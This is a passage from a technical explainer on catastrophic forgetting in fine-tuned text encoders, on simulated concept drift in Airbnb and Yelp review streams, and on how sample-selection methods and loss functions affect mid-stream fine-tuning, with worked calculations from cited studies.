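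They also found a real case similar to the rotation example. Training on a new task turned the embeddings of old texts towards the region that the new task occupied, so the classifier assigned them to the new task's classes. Texts that were close together before the update mostly stayed close together, which is why a new classifier could still separate the old classes.

This control is imperfect because the refitted classifier trains on labelled old texts, so a high score may reflect what it has just learned rather than what the encoder kept. Zheng and colleagues obtained high refitted scores on classifying users' requests even with models that had started from random weights, without pretraining. A high refitted score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the encoder retained earlier knowledge. The score can also understate what the encoder retained, because a linear classifier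 can miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

Researchers have also found direct evidence that encoders lose information. In *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained four encoders on sequences of tasks, then fitted new classifiers to detect features of grammar and meaning, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped or whether a verb was in the past tense. After one sequence of four tasks, scores on the grammatical features fell, relative to the original encoders, by an average of 6.5% for BERT and about 20% for RoBERTa, a model with a similar design. Scores on meaning fell by 0.7% for BERT and 11.3% for RoBERTa. Training on the same tasks in reverse order did less damage, and BERT's scores on meaning rose by 1%.

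These results are compatible with those of Tao and colleagues. An encoder may keep the distinctions it was trained on and lose general ones that none of its tasks required. For a company, that loss would matter when the stream changes again and the new reviews require a distinction the encoder used to make. Image networks also show both retention and loss. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear map from the new features back to the old coordinates restored most of the lost accuracy, but some remained missing for nearly every training method.

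In a stream, the incremental classifier's usual updates partly refit it, so mismatch on current text should fade. Lost information keeps causing errors for as long as texts that need it arrive. If old and new reviews have moved in the same way, as in the half-turn example, adjusting to the new ones also corrects the labels of the old ones. If they have moved differently, the classifier can recover completely on current text and still mislabel old reviews.

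### How re-test experiments measure forgetting

Most experiments on forgetting train a model on a fixed sequence of tasks and test it again on each earlier one. Let a(j, i) be the accuracy on task i after the model has finished training on task j. With N tasks in total, the forgetting of task i is

F(i) = a(i, i) − a(N, i),

the drop from its accuracy just after training on task i to its accuracy at the end. Average forgetting is the mean of F(i) over the first N − 1 tasks, since nothing follows the last one. Backward transfer is the same quantity with the opposite sign. It is positive when later training has improved an earlier task. The system in the invented 2019 example, whose accuracy on old reviews fell from 80 to 65%, has a forgetting of 15 points and a backward transfer of −15.

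The average can mislead because an improvement on one task can offset a loss on another. It also doesn't measure how well the model learned the tasks in the first place, so a model that learned nothing would show no forgetting.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation of BERT

Both problems affect an experiment on BERT by Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*. The model trained on four public English tasks, each with two possible labels, in this order:

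1. RTE: does one sentence follow from another?
2. MRPC: do two sentences mean the same?
3. CoLA: is a sentence grammatical?
4. SST-2: is a passage from a film review positive or negative?

Pandey compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. In BERT, a matrix in the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that combines information from different words, has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. With the rank of 8 that Pandey used, B and A together have 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 weights. Applied to two such matrices in each of the 12 layers, LoRA trains about 295,000 weights plus a small classifier, or 0.3% of the model.

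Pandey ran each method five times with different random seeds, making three passes over each task's training data. Forgetting averaged 19.9 points under full fine-tuning (range 12.1 to 25.0) and 0.6 points under LoRA (range −2.0 to 2.1). Under full fine-tuning, scores fell by 23.7 points on MRPC, 21.4 on CoLA and 14.4 on RTE. Under LoRA, the RTE score fell by 3.3 points, MRPC stayed about level and CoLA improved slightly.

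LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning but had a lower final accuracy, averaging 59.5% over the four tasks compared with 64.5%. Adding three quarters of a model's average forgetting to its final accuracy gives its average accuracy on the tasks just after training on each one. The factor is three quarters because only three of the four tasks could lose accuracy. The table also includes elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which trains all the weights but penalises changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks. Its penalty approximates the curvature term.

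| Method | Accuracy just after training (calculated) | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.4 | 19.9 | 64.5 |
| LoRA | 60.0 | 0.6 | 59.5 |
| EWC, strongest penalty | 78.6 | 15.5 | 67.0 |

Always guessing the most common label scores about 53% on RTE, 68% on MRPC, 69% on CoLA and 51% on SST-2, an average of 60%. The LoRA models did no better than that on average, even immediately after training, so they had learned little that they could forget. One likely reason is that Pandey used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for both methods, while LoRA typically needs a higher one. The experiment is good evidence that full fine-tuning on unrelated tasks damages earlier skills, but weak evidence that LoRA would protect a skill it had learned.

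Pandey found similar evidence after adding two more tasks to the sequence. Average forgetting under LoRA was still only 5.6 points, but performance on MRPC fell by about 36 points, and gains on other tasks partly offset that loss in the average. A model that switched from always answering "same meaning" to always answering "different meaning" would lose 37 points on MRPC, so the drop may reflect a change in default answer rather than any loss of skill.

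In a separate test with three seeds, Pandey froze different parts of BERT. Forgetting was 14.8 points with the top two layers trainable, 13.2 with only the top layer trainable, and 5.2 when the attention weights in that layer were also frozen. With the whole encoder frozen and only the classifier training, it was 3.1. Limiting which weights can change reduces forgetting, as expected from the expansion of the old loss. In a stream system, however, freezing the whole encoder means it is not fine-tuned, so the problem of a stale model returns.

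### Replay

Replay mixes stored earlier examples into training on new data. In the two-weight example, alternating between the two reviews after the harmful step shrinks the error on the old review by a quarter each round, from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.28. The weights approach (1, −1), which fits both reviews.

Replaying a small number of old texts can have a large effect on a language model. The experiments that Tao and colleagues built on usually replayed 100 old texts after every 10,000 new ones, which adds only four training steps. When Tao and colleagues examined BERT during such steps, the classifier's weights hardly moved, while the embeddings of old texts rotated back towards the weights for their correct classes. Four steps may be enough because the model only has to undo this rotation rather than relearn the task.

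Lanzillotta and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks. A small store of old images kept the old classes separable in the embeddings, but the classifier needed a far larger store to stay accurate. With few stored examples, many boundaries fit all of them, and most are wrong for the rest of the class.

When the amount of training is fixed, each old example that is replayed takes the place of a new one. Engineers usually choose the proportion of old examples in advance. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that varies it with the amount of forgetting. The experiments used continued pretraining, in which a generative language model keeps learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a new kind of text. The new texts were legal documents in some runs and German texts in others, and the old texts came from a general collection.

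At each step, the program draws about 2,048 candidate passages, half of them new and half old, and computes the model's current loss on each. It then subtracts a reference loss:

- For a new passage, the reference is the loss of a specialist model that has already trained on the new texts until it stopped improving. The difference estimates how much is left to learn.
- For an old passage, the reference is the loss of the original model before the update. The difference measures how much the model has forgotten.

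The program trains on the 1,024 passages with the highest differences. At the start, the current and original models are identical, so every old passage scores zero and new text dominates the batch. As the model learns the new texts and forgets old ones, more old passages enter the batch. By the end of training, old passages made up 19 to 32% of the batch.

Thede and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out general text, computed separately for each source and then averaged. They also measured it as the drop in accuracy on multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability. Both measures count an improvement as zero, so a gain in one area cannot offset a decline in another, as it did in Pandey's average.

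Before the update, Nemotron, a model with 12 billion weights, had a loss of 1.492 on legal text.

| Training | Loss on new legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Replay on Demand (21% on average) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

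The model without replay and the model with Replay on Demand had nearly the same loss on new legal text, at 0.972 and 0.967. On general text, however, the loss rose by 0.553 without replay and by 0.071 with it, so the probability assigned to the correct next token fell by roughly 42% and 7% respectively. Cossu and colleagues found this gap between current and earlier performance in a small digit network, and it also appears here in a large language model.

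Most of the benefit came from having any replay. A fixed 10% replay removed more than three quarters of the rise in general loss without hurting performance on the new text. Choosing passages by how much the model had forgotten them helped further. When Nemotron trained on German, the sources it forgot most without replay appeared in the batches at up to 2.1 times their share of the old texts. That run ended with a loss of 1.788 on German and a 5.0-point drop in test accuracy, compared with 1.813 and 4.9 points for a fixed 32% replay. Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the 0.1-point difference in accuracy is not meaningful. Their method also needs extra computation to score the candidates and train the specialist.

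The two measures of forgetting, general loss and test accuracy, did not always agree. Qwen3.5's original training data are not public, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a substitute. After the 9-billion-weight version had trained on German, general loss rose less with Replay on Demand than with a fixed 17% replay (0.028 against 0.035), but test accuracy fell more (6.1 points against 5.2). The gap was widest in reasoning. Qwen had not fully learned the substitute texts beforehand, so its first-order term was not zero, and training on them could lower the loss without restoring any earlier skill. A company runs the same risk if it replays a convenient set of old texts that does not represent what it wants the encoder to keep.

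### Artificial task boundaries

All these experiments require knowing when one task ends and the next begins. The boundary determines which data count as old, when to record the baseline accuracy, and which tests to repeat. Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* that many real streams have no clear boundaries. For example, guests do not switch from writing about heating to writing about Wi-Fi from one day to the next.

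The size of the forgetting therefore can't be generalized to a stream. Pandey's model switched from judging grammar to judging film reviews and saw no more grammar examples after that. In a review stream, the task stays the same, the language changes gradually, and many texts of the older kind keep arriving and correcting the classifier. This should usually make forgetting milder than 19.9 points, but how much milder can't be measured from a sequence of separate tasks.

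Testing only at task boundaries can also miss temporary damage. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained image networks on a sequence of 20 tasks and tested them after every batch of ten new images. With ordinary replay, accuracy on the previous task dropped sharply whenever a new one began, then partly recovered. Final average accuracy was 28.2%, while a score based mainly on the lowest accuracy on each earlier task was 12.5%. A company whose system labels reviews all day would get less accurate labels during those drops, even if a test at the end of the month showed good accuracy.

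Finally, a re-test covers only the skills someone thought to include. Pandey's experiment tested the three earlier tasks but not, for instance, the ability to predict missing words. When a stream isn't divided into tasks, an evaluator can hold out labelled texts from different calendar periods and test each version of the system on all of them, as experiments on dated collections do.

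## How drift is simulated in text streams

To measure how a system copes with drift, researchers need to know when the drift happened. The dates on the texts don't show this, and nobody records when a new word or complaint became common. Many researchers therefore take a stream of real texts and change it themselves from a chosen item onwards. If the score falls right after that item, they can attribute the fall to their change.

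### Few text streams have marked changes

For their systematic review of concept drift in text streams, Garcia and colleagues searched five databases for papers published between 2018 and August 2024. They found 870 and kept 48. Most of the rest were duplicates or unrelated, often because they studied how language changes over decades with methods that cannot run on a stream. The review sorts drift in text into four categories, and a paper can belong to more than one:

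- Real drift, a change in the labelling rule, appears in 44 of the 48 papers.
- Virtual drift, a change in which texts arrive, appears in four.
- Semantic shift, a change in what a word means, appears in three.
- Feature drift is a change in which words, or which coordinates of a vector, are useful for the task. One of the reviewed papers measured a 78% change in the most frequent Twitter hashtags between 2013 and 2019, but only a 38% change in the word fragments that BERT uses.

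Researchers probably know less about changing labelling rules than the figure of 44 suggests, because the review counts topic drift as real drift even when only the mix of topics has changed. That change is virtual drift under Gama and colleagues' definition.

Only one dataset in the 48 papers marks drifts that occurred naturally. It holds 37,126 tweets about a football match between the Brazilian club Internacional and Colo-Colo of Chile. Internacional had lost the first match 2–0, and its supporters' mood turned positive as the team scored in the second. These changes were easy to date because a goal has an exact time, whereas review sites have no comparable events. Researchers inserted the other labelled drifts that the review mentions.

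Garcia and colleagues found that no dataset appeared in more than three of the papers they reviewed, which makes results hard to compare. Some researchers had improvised drifts by sorting texts by topic, so that each new topic counted as a change. Others had rearranged the years, for example by placing reviews from 2015 before those from 2012. Garcia and colleagues call both approaches unrealistic, especially the second, because it breaks chronological order.

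For tables of numbers, a program can generate the whole stream and switch from one distribution to another at a set item. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), experiments on drift detectors almost always use such streams because the experiments require knowing exactly when each change happens, even though the artificial data may not represent real data well. *CaDrift* (2026) also criticizes most generators for drawing each item independently of the previous ones. It offers a generator whose items depend on earlier ones, but that generator also produces only tables.

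These generators don't work for text, because changing some of the numbers in an embedding may produce one that doesn't match any possible sentence. A simulation for text has to change the words, the labels or the selection of texts instead.

### Four ways to change a stream of reviews

*Methods for Generating Drift in Text Streams* (Garcia, Koerich and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to do this. The table shows each one applied to the same review, which originally had four stars out of five.

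| Method | Review after the change | Label | Texts | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good prices and friendly service | 4 stars | as before | as before |
| Class swap | Good prices and friendly service | 2 stars | as before | changed |
| Class shift | Good prices and friendly service | 5 stars | as before | changed |
| Time-slice removal | Deleted if it dates from a removed year, otherwise identical | 4 stars | different selection | as before |
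| Adjective swap | Bad prices and unfriendly service | 4 stars | changed | changed |

**Class swap** simulates abrupt real drift by exchanging opposite labels from a chosen item onwards. On a five-star scale, one star swaps with five and two with four, while three stays the same. With three sentiment labels, positive swaps with negative and neutral stays the same.

**Class shift** replaces each label with the next one, and the last label with the first. The four-star review gets five stars after one shift, one star after a second and two stars after a third. Each shift takes effect at a single item, so the result is a series of abrupt real drifts, although Garcia and colleagues describe the change as gradual. With three labels, the third shift restores the original labels. With two labels, class shift and class swap are the same.

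**Time-slice removal** needs dated texts. The program picks three years at random, deletes every review from those years, and draws its sample from the rest in date order. If a deleted year fell between two remaining years, the stream jumps from one period's writing to another's. Deleting the first or last year creates no jump. The method tests whether such jumps hurt the classifier. It does not change the labelling rule, although customers' rating habits may have changed during the missing year.

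**Adjective swap** rewrites the texts and keeps the labels:

1. A program that identifies parts of speech marks the adjectives, here "good" and "friendly".
2. The program looks up their antonyms in WordNet, a database of relations between words.
3. It replaces each adjective that has an antonym and leaves the others alone.
4. The review keeps its original label.

WordNet lists "evil" and "ill" as well as "bad" as antonyms of "good", and "hostile" as an antonym of "friendly", so the method could also produce "evil prices and hostile service". A review such as "I loved it" contains no adjective, so it stays unchanged. The method changes p(x), because reviews that were full of praise now look like complaints. It also changes p(y|x), because a text about bad prices and unfriendly service would previously have had one or two stars and now has four.

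Garcia and colleagues credit adjective swap to Bravo-Marquez, Khanchandani and Pfahringer (2022), but the procedure in that paper, *Incremental Word Vectors for Time-Evolving Sentiment Lexicon Induction*, was different. Bravo-Marquez and colleagues wanted to keep a list of positive and negative words up to date from a stream of tweets. They picked some words at random and swapped their contexts, the words around them, with the contexts of words of the opposite sentiment. A formerly positive word then appeared among the words that usually surround negative words, and the program had to detect the change. This resembles how a word's connotation really changes, whereas replacing adjectives with their antonyms reverses what each review says.

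The simulation method determines which part of the system the drift can test. Class swap and class shift change the labels but not the texts, so a frozen encoder produces the same embeddings as it would without the drift. No new words appear and no words change meaning, so the encoder cannot go out of date in the usual sense, and only the classifier has to adapt. Because these are real drifts, a low score on the old labels afterwards would be a sign of adaptation rather than harmful forgetting.

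### The Airbnb and Yelp streams

Garcia and colleagues tried out the four methods on two collections of dated reviews. The Airbnb reviews came from Inside Airbnb, a site that publishes data on the platform's listings. They selected New York City and prepared the reviews in three steps:

1. A language-identification model determined the language of each review.
2. They discarded everything that was not in English.
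3. A sentiment model called Twitter RoBERTa Base, which was trained on tweets, labelled each remaining review as negative, neutral or positive.

This left 879,938 reviews. Because the labels come from another model, scores on this stream measure how well a classifier imitates that model rather than how well it recognises what guests felt. The Yelp collection has 5,261,670 reviews of more than 150,000 businesses, and its labels are the customers' own star ratings. Yelp reviews are harder to classify, partly because four-star and five-star reviews often look alike.

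From each collection they drew ten samples of 200,000 reviews, preserving class proportions and chronological order. They then copied each sample and applied a different drift to each copy, with either one label swap at item 50,000 or three shifts at items 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000. Adjective swap had a version for each schedule. Time-slice removal needed separate samples because it deletes reviews before sampling.

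A drifted copy and its undrifted original contain the same first 50,000 reviews, so any difference in their final accuracy comes from the drift. However, the ten samples are not fully independent. Two Airbnb samples share about 45,000 reviews on average, which partly explains why results vary little between runs.

The encoder was a small version of SBERT that turns each review into 384 numbers, and it stayed frozen throughout. Garcia and colleagues fed the embeddings to three kinds of incremental classifier:

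- A linear support vector machine (SVM), as in the fine-tuning experiments on these reviews.
- Gaussian naive Bayes, which tracks how each coordinate of the embeddings is distributed within each class and picks the class that fits a new review best.
- An adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that vote. It ran once without a drift detector and once with one, in which case it can replace trees when their error rate changes.

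They reported accuracy and cumulative macro F1 at the end of the stream, and plotted macro F1 computed separately for each consecutive window of 1,000 reviews. The table gives the final accuracy and macro F1 on Airbnb, in that order.

| Classifier | No drift | Class swap | Class shift | Time-slice removal | One adjective swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.2 / 75.1 | 97.2 / 86.8 | 97.1 / 96.8 | 97.2 / 75.2 | 96.6 / 69.9 |
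| Forest | 96.3 / 58.8 | 94.0 / 71.1 | 82.6 / 81.3 | 96.3 / 58.8 | 96.1 / 56.5 |
| Forest with detector | 96.2 / 56.7 | 96.2 / 73.3 | 95.9 / 95.6 | 96.2 / 57.6 | 96.1 / 55.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.7 / 56.3 | 53.9 / 46.3 | 49.0 / 41.6 | 84.4 / 56.0 | 79.1 / 49.7 |

### How quickly the classifiers recovered

In the windowed plots, performance generally dropped after the labels or adjectives changed, and the SVM recovered fastest. Class swap lowered the SVM's accuracy on Airbnb from 97.24% to 97.20%, which is 80 extra mistakes in 200,000 reviews. Nearly every review had a new label after the swap, so a classifier that never adapted would have been wrong almost every time. The SVM must therefore have needed only on the order of a hundred reviews to learn the reversed labels.

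The same calculation gives about 100 extra mistakes for the forest with a drift detector, 4,600 for the forest without one, and 62,000 for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes made so many because its description of each class still included the 50,000 reviews from before the swap, and it took many new reviews to outweigh them.

For the SVM, 80 mistakes in a 1,000-review window would lower that window's accuracy by eight points, although they barely change the final score.

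Adjective swap caused about 1,240 extra SVM mistakes, some fifteen times as many as class swap, although it looks like the milder change. Class swap only relabels the same groups of reviews. They remain as easy to separate as before, so the SVM's accuracy recovers once it has learned the new labels. Adjective swap makes the reviews themselves harder to classify because it reverses the meaning of some words and leaves others unchanged, mixing praise and complaint within a single sentence. More training on such texts cannot fully make up for that. The effect was larger on Yelp, where the SVM's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 55.0%.

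With three adjective swaps on Yelp, performance fell after the first and third but rose after the second. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had not completely forgotten the earlier concept. Their explanation implies that the second swap restored the original adjectives. If it did, the stream contained a recurring drift, and the next-item score could show whether the classifiers had kept what they knew. But the rise is weak evidence that they had, because the original reviews are easier to classify than the altered ones. Performance would also rise for a classifier that had forgotten everything and quickly relearned it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the first few predictions after item 100,000 with those of a new classifier trained only on altered reviews.

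Class shift on Airbnb includes a similar test, because the third shift, at item 150,000, restores the original labels. A system that had retained the old rule could have an advantage at that point. But the SVM relearns a whole set of labels so quickly that the advantage would last for perhaps a hundred reviews and hardly affect the final score.

### A null result and an unplanned drift

Time-slice removal had almost no effect. The SVM's macro F1 was 75.17 on Airbnb and 44.63 on Yelp, compared with 75.12 and 44.58 on the ordinary streams. The other classifiers also performed steadily. Of the four methods, only this one kept every text and label genuine, so the result suggests that skipping a year or so of change in review language does little harm to a system with a frozen encoder and a classifier that keeps learning.

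This evidence is limited, however. Because the years were chosen at random, some of the cuts may have fallen at the edge of the collection, where they would leave no gap. Averaging across samples would also blur the effects of cuts made at different points. A real jump could go unnoticed if the classifier recovered within a hundred reviews. The result doesn't show how a missing year would affect a system that has stopped learning, for which it might matter much more.

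An unplanned drift also appeared in the Airbnb data near item 80,000, where performance changed visibly in every scenario except time-slice removal. Garcia and colleagues do not identify the cause. The drift must have been virtual, since a fixed model supplied the labels. It may be absent after time-slice removal because the period responsible was among the deleted years, or because the deletion moved that period to a different place in each stream.

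The unplanned drift shows why a simulation should be compared with a copy of the stream that has no simulated drift. The disturbance at item 80,000 appears in both streams, but an evaluator who looked only at the one with a class swap at item 50,000 might mistake it for a delayed effect of the swap.

### Why macro F1 rises when the labels rotate

The most surprising result in the Airbnb table is for class shift, where three abrupt changes of every label raised the SVM's macro F1 from 75.1 to 96.8 while its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 97.1%. Garcia and colleagues do not explain the rise. The explanation below is inferred from their scores and extends the earlier invented example, in which two classes swap halfway through a stream and pooling alone raises the cumulative macro F1.

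About 2.5% of the Airbnb reviews are negative, 2.5% neutral and 95% positive. These shares come from a 2025 relabelling of the data, so those in the 2024 streams may differ a little. Each class shift hands the dominant group of reviews to a different label:

| Items | Negative (%) | Neutral (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 95 |
| 50,001 to 100,000 | 95 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
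| 100,001 to 150,000 | 2.5 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 150,001 to 200,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Whole stream | 25.6 | 25.6 | 48.8 |

Classes are still as unbalanced within each quarter, but no label is rare over the whole stream. The effect on macro F1 can be calculated by assuming that the SVM predicts each class about as often as it occurs and does equally well on the two rare groups. The scores without drift, 97.2 and 75.1, then imply that out of every 100 reviews it correctly labels 94.08 of the 95 in the dominant group and 1.58 of the 2.5 in each rare group, which gives an F1 of 0.99 for the dominant group and 0.63 for each rare one.

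Now suppose that the labels rotate and the SVM loses nothing at all. Take 100 reviews from each quarter. The negative label covers the dominant group in one quarter and a rare group in the other three, so its F1 is

(94.08 + 3 × 1.58) / (95 + 3 × 2.5) = 98.82 / 102.5 = 0.964.

The neutral label gets the same score. The positive label covers the dominant group twice, which gives

(2 × 94.08 + 2 × 1.58) / (2 × 95 + 2 × 2.5) = 191.32 / 195 = 0.981.

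The average of the three is 0.970, so the expected macro F1 is 97.0. Garcia and colleagues measured 96.8. Shares of 2, 2 and 96% would also give 97.0, so the result does not depend on the exact proportions. For class swap, where the neutral label stays rare, the same method predicts 86.1, and the measured value was 86.8. Pooling accounts for nearly the whole rise in both cases, so the classifier need not have improved.

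The random forest without a detector is a more extreme case. Under class shift, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 82.6%, which meant about 27,000 more mistakes, yet its macro F1 rose from 58.8 to 81.3. Someone who read only the macro F1 would conclude that the drift had helped. The SVM's macro F1 on Yelp also rose under class shift, from 44.6 to 56.4, while its accuracy fell slightly.

The rotation makes forgetting harder to detect because it stops macro F1 from giving the rare groups of reviews enough weight. If an update left the system unable to recognise either rare group, and it always predicted whichever label was most common at the time, its macro F1 without drift would be about 32, compared with 75 for the real SVM. Under class shift, its macro F1 would be about 95, only two points below the real SVM's 97.

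Windowed macro F1 avoids the problem as long as each window lies within one quarter. Within a quarter, one label covers 95% of the reviews and the other two are rare, regardless of which label is the common one, so a classifier that has recovered from the shift returns to a score of about 75. Final macro F1 scores can still be used to compare two systems on the same drifted stream, but not to compare one system across different kinds of drift. The same is true of later experiments that fine-tune encoders under these simulated drifts.

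### Realistic texts or known change points

Garcia and colleagues concede that some of their methods may seem to create unrealistic scenarios. They argue that the field needs benchmarks with varied and difficult drifts at known positions, and that their streams at least preserve chronological order. This argument is convincing as far as recovery speed is concerned, since measuring it requires knowing when a drift began.

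Simulated drift is a less convincing basis for expecting the same results on natural drift. Class shift abruptly turns five-star reviews into one-star reviews, which customers would not do on their own, although something similar might happen if a site reversed its rating scale or a software error mixed up the labels. If ratings became more generous over time, some three-star reviews would move to four stars and some four-star reviews to five, but five stars would not become one. Words such as "sick" can change from criticism to praise, but they do so one at a time and only for some speakers. Three of the four methods change nearly everything at once, while the changes made by time-slice removal had little effect on the classifiers.

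*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes a way to choose what share of labels changes, using data from the online retailer Trendyol. It uses two labelling rules, one based on how similar products look and the other on how similar their texts are. Before the drift, all labels follow the visual rule. Afterwards, items within a chosen scope get the textual rule's label with a chosen probability. The share of labels that change is roughly that probability, times the share of items in scope, times the share of those on which the two rules disagree. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, for instance, 5% of labels would change, whereas class swap changes about 97% of labels on Airbnb. A classifier cannot adapt to such a partial change just by swapping its class names.

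The position of the drift is another arbitrary choice. If every stream changes at item 50,000, the results may depend on what else happens near that item. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, address this with random, repeated simulations on real data:

1. They shuffle the stream, so that any natural drift is spread evenly over it.
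2. They pick a random item between 50 and 80% of the way through as the start of the drift.
3. From there on, they transform each item before the classifier predicts it. For a gradual drift, the probability of a transformation rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of items.
4. They repeat the procedure 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, with a new shuffle and a new starting point.

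Their four transformations relabel one class as another, drop many items of one class, drop items in which a chosen feature is above its median, and rearrange the order of the features. They tested 14 drift detectors on seven datasets, tuning each detector on six and testing it on the seventh. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set delay after the drift. The detectors SEED and STEPD did well most consistently. Gradual drifts were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

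In their experiments, a detector that monitored only the features, without labels or errors, ranked first on every dataset when the features abruptly changed order. When one class abruptly received another's label, the same detector's average rank was 13.1 out of 14, because the features had not changed. A detector that monitored only the embeddings of reviews would also miss a simulated class swap, which changes the labels but not the text.

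In text streams, the equivalent of rearranging features is to rearrange the coordinates of the embeddings, leaving the texts unchanged. If a program put the coordinates of every embedding in the same new order, the embeddings would no longer match the classifier but would lose no information, as in the half-turn example. Such a test would show how much of the damage after real fine-tuning the classifier could repair by itself.

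None of the seven datasets contains text, and Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling destroys the order of time. This is a serious loss for a text stream, because reviews from the same period share topics and vocabulary, which helps an encoder fine-tuned on recent reviews. An evaluator could start the drift at a different random item in each run without shuffling the reviews, and process an undrifted copy alongside, so that natural changes like the one near item 80,000 affect both copies equally.

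## Fine-tuning once in mid-stream: loss functions and text selection compared

In the simulated-drift experiments, the encoder stayed frozen while the reviews or their labels changed. In their fine-tuning experiment, Garcia and colleagues left the Airbnb and Yelp streams unaltered and fine-tuned the encoder once, a quarter of the way through. They compared four loss functions and seven ways of choosing the training texts. With two of the loss functions, the system performed so much worse after fine-tuning that they suspected catastrophic forgetting.

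### Protocol

Each run had six steps:

1. The program draws a stream of 200,000 reviews from one of the two collections, preserving the class proportions.
2. The encoder and an incremental SVM label the reviews one at a time, and the SVM learns from each true label.
3. A buffer stores the first 50,000 reviews.
4. At item 50,000, a selection method draws 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 reviews from the buffer.
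5. The program fine-tunes the encoder on this sample with one of the four loss functions.
6. The system labels the other 150,000 reviews with the updated encoder, and the program computes the cumulative macro F1 over the whole stream.

The baseline was the same system without step 5. For each collection, Garcia and colleagues ran 112 combinations of selection method, loss function and sample size, five times each. They updated early to make the effects easier to spot.

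Every combination used ten passes over the sample, batches of 32, and 100 warm-up steps during which the learning rate rises to its full value. Garcia and colleagues took these settings from common practice in the software's documentation. A loss function may therefore have done badly partly because the settings did not suit it.

The fixed settings also make the effect of sample size hard to interpret. With a loss function that takes single reviews, 500 texts give 16 batches per pass and 160 training steps, more than half of them warm-up, while 5,000 texts give 1,570 steps. The larger sample therefore provides both more varied text and about ten times as much training, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

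### How the program chose the texts

Fine-tuning on all 50,000 reviews would take too long, so the program has to pick some. Random selection gives every review the same chance. The other methods calculate a weight for each review and draw it with probability proportional to that weight.

Length-based selection counts the words in a review and rescales the count using the shortest and longest reviews in the buffer. The idea is that a longer text is more likely to contain something new.

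TF-IDF selection favours reviews with distinctive words. Each word's score is the number of times it occurs in the review multiplied by log(n / number of reviews that contain it), where n is the number of reviews in the buffer. In a buffer of 50,000, a word that occurs in 500 reviews scores 4.6 per use, and a word that occurs in 25,000 scores 0.7. A review's weight is the sum of its words' scores, so this method also tends to favour long reviews.

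Garcia and colleagues proposed a new method, the WordPieceToken ratio, which weights each text by its number of wordpieces divided by its number of words. BERT splits words outside its vocabulary into fragments called wordpieces, so texts with many unfamiliar words get higher weights. In their example, "Extramedullary toxicity was limited to hypothyroidism", BERT splits the first word into four pieces and the last into six, and keeps the other four whole. That makes 14 pieces for six words, a weight of 14/6 = 2.33. A sentence made up entirely of familiar words has a weight of 1, so the medical sentence is 2.33 times as likely to enter the sample.

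Ordinary reviews contain few words like "hypothyroidism". If five words in a 50-word review split into three pieces each, the ratio of pieces to words is 60/50 = 1.2, which makes the review only 20% more likely to be drawn than one without unfamiliar words. On such text the method should behave much like random selection. It also does not distinguish new words that matter from misspellings or hosts' surnames.

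The three weighted methods each have a second version that favours rare classes:

adjusted weight = weight × (number of reviews in the buffer / number of reviews in the same class).

On Airbnb, where about 2.5% of reviews are negative, 2.5% neutral and 95% positive, the factor is 40 for the rare classes and 1.05 for positive reviews. A random sample of 500 contains about 12 negative and 12 neutral reviews, while a class-weighted sample contains roughly equal numbers of all three classes. A sample of 5,000 can't be balanced this way because the buffer has only about 1,250 reviews of each rare class.

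Garcia and colleagues did not test random selection with class weights, so any advantage of the class-weighted ratio over random selection could come from the class weights, the ratio or both.

### What the four loss functions train the encoder to do

The loss function determines which embeddings move closer together during fine-tuning and which move apart. All four loss functions are available in Sentence Transformers, the standard software library for SBERT, and the descriptions below follow Sentence Transformers' *Losses*.

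Batch All Triplets loss uses the class of each review. Within a batch it forms every possible triplet of an anchor, another review of the same class and a review of a different class. The loss for a triplet is

max(d(anchor, same class) − d(anchor, different class) + m, 0),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, 5 by default. If the same-class review is 4 units from the anchor and the other is 7 units away, the loss is 4 − 7 + 5 = 2. Training pulls the first closer and pushes the second away until the gap between the two distances reaches 5. This suits the SVM, which needs reviews of the same class to lie on the same side of a boundary.

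With softmax loss, which Reimers and Gurevych used to train SBERT, a small output layer predicts a label for each pair of texts. Garcia and colleagues used the distance between the two classes as the label. For example, a pair of five-star reviews is labelled 0, and a one-star review paired with a five-star review is labelled 4. The loss is low for any arrangement of embeddings that lets the output layer predict this distance, and it does not directly pull embeddings together or push them apart.

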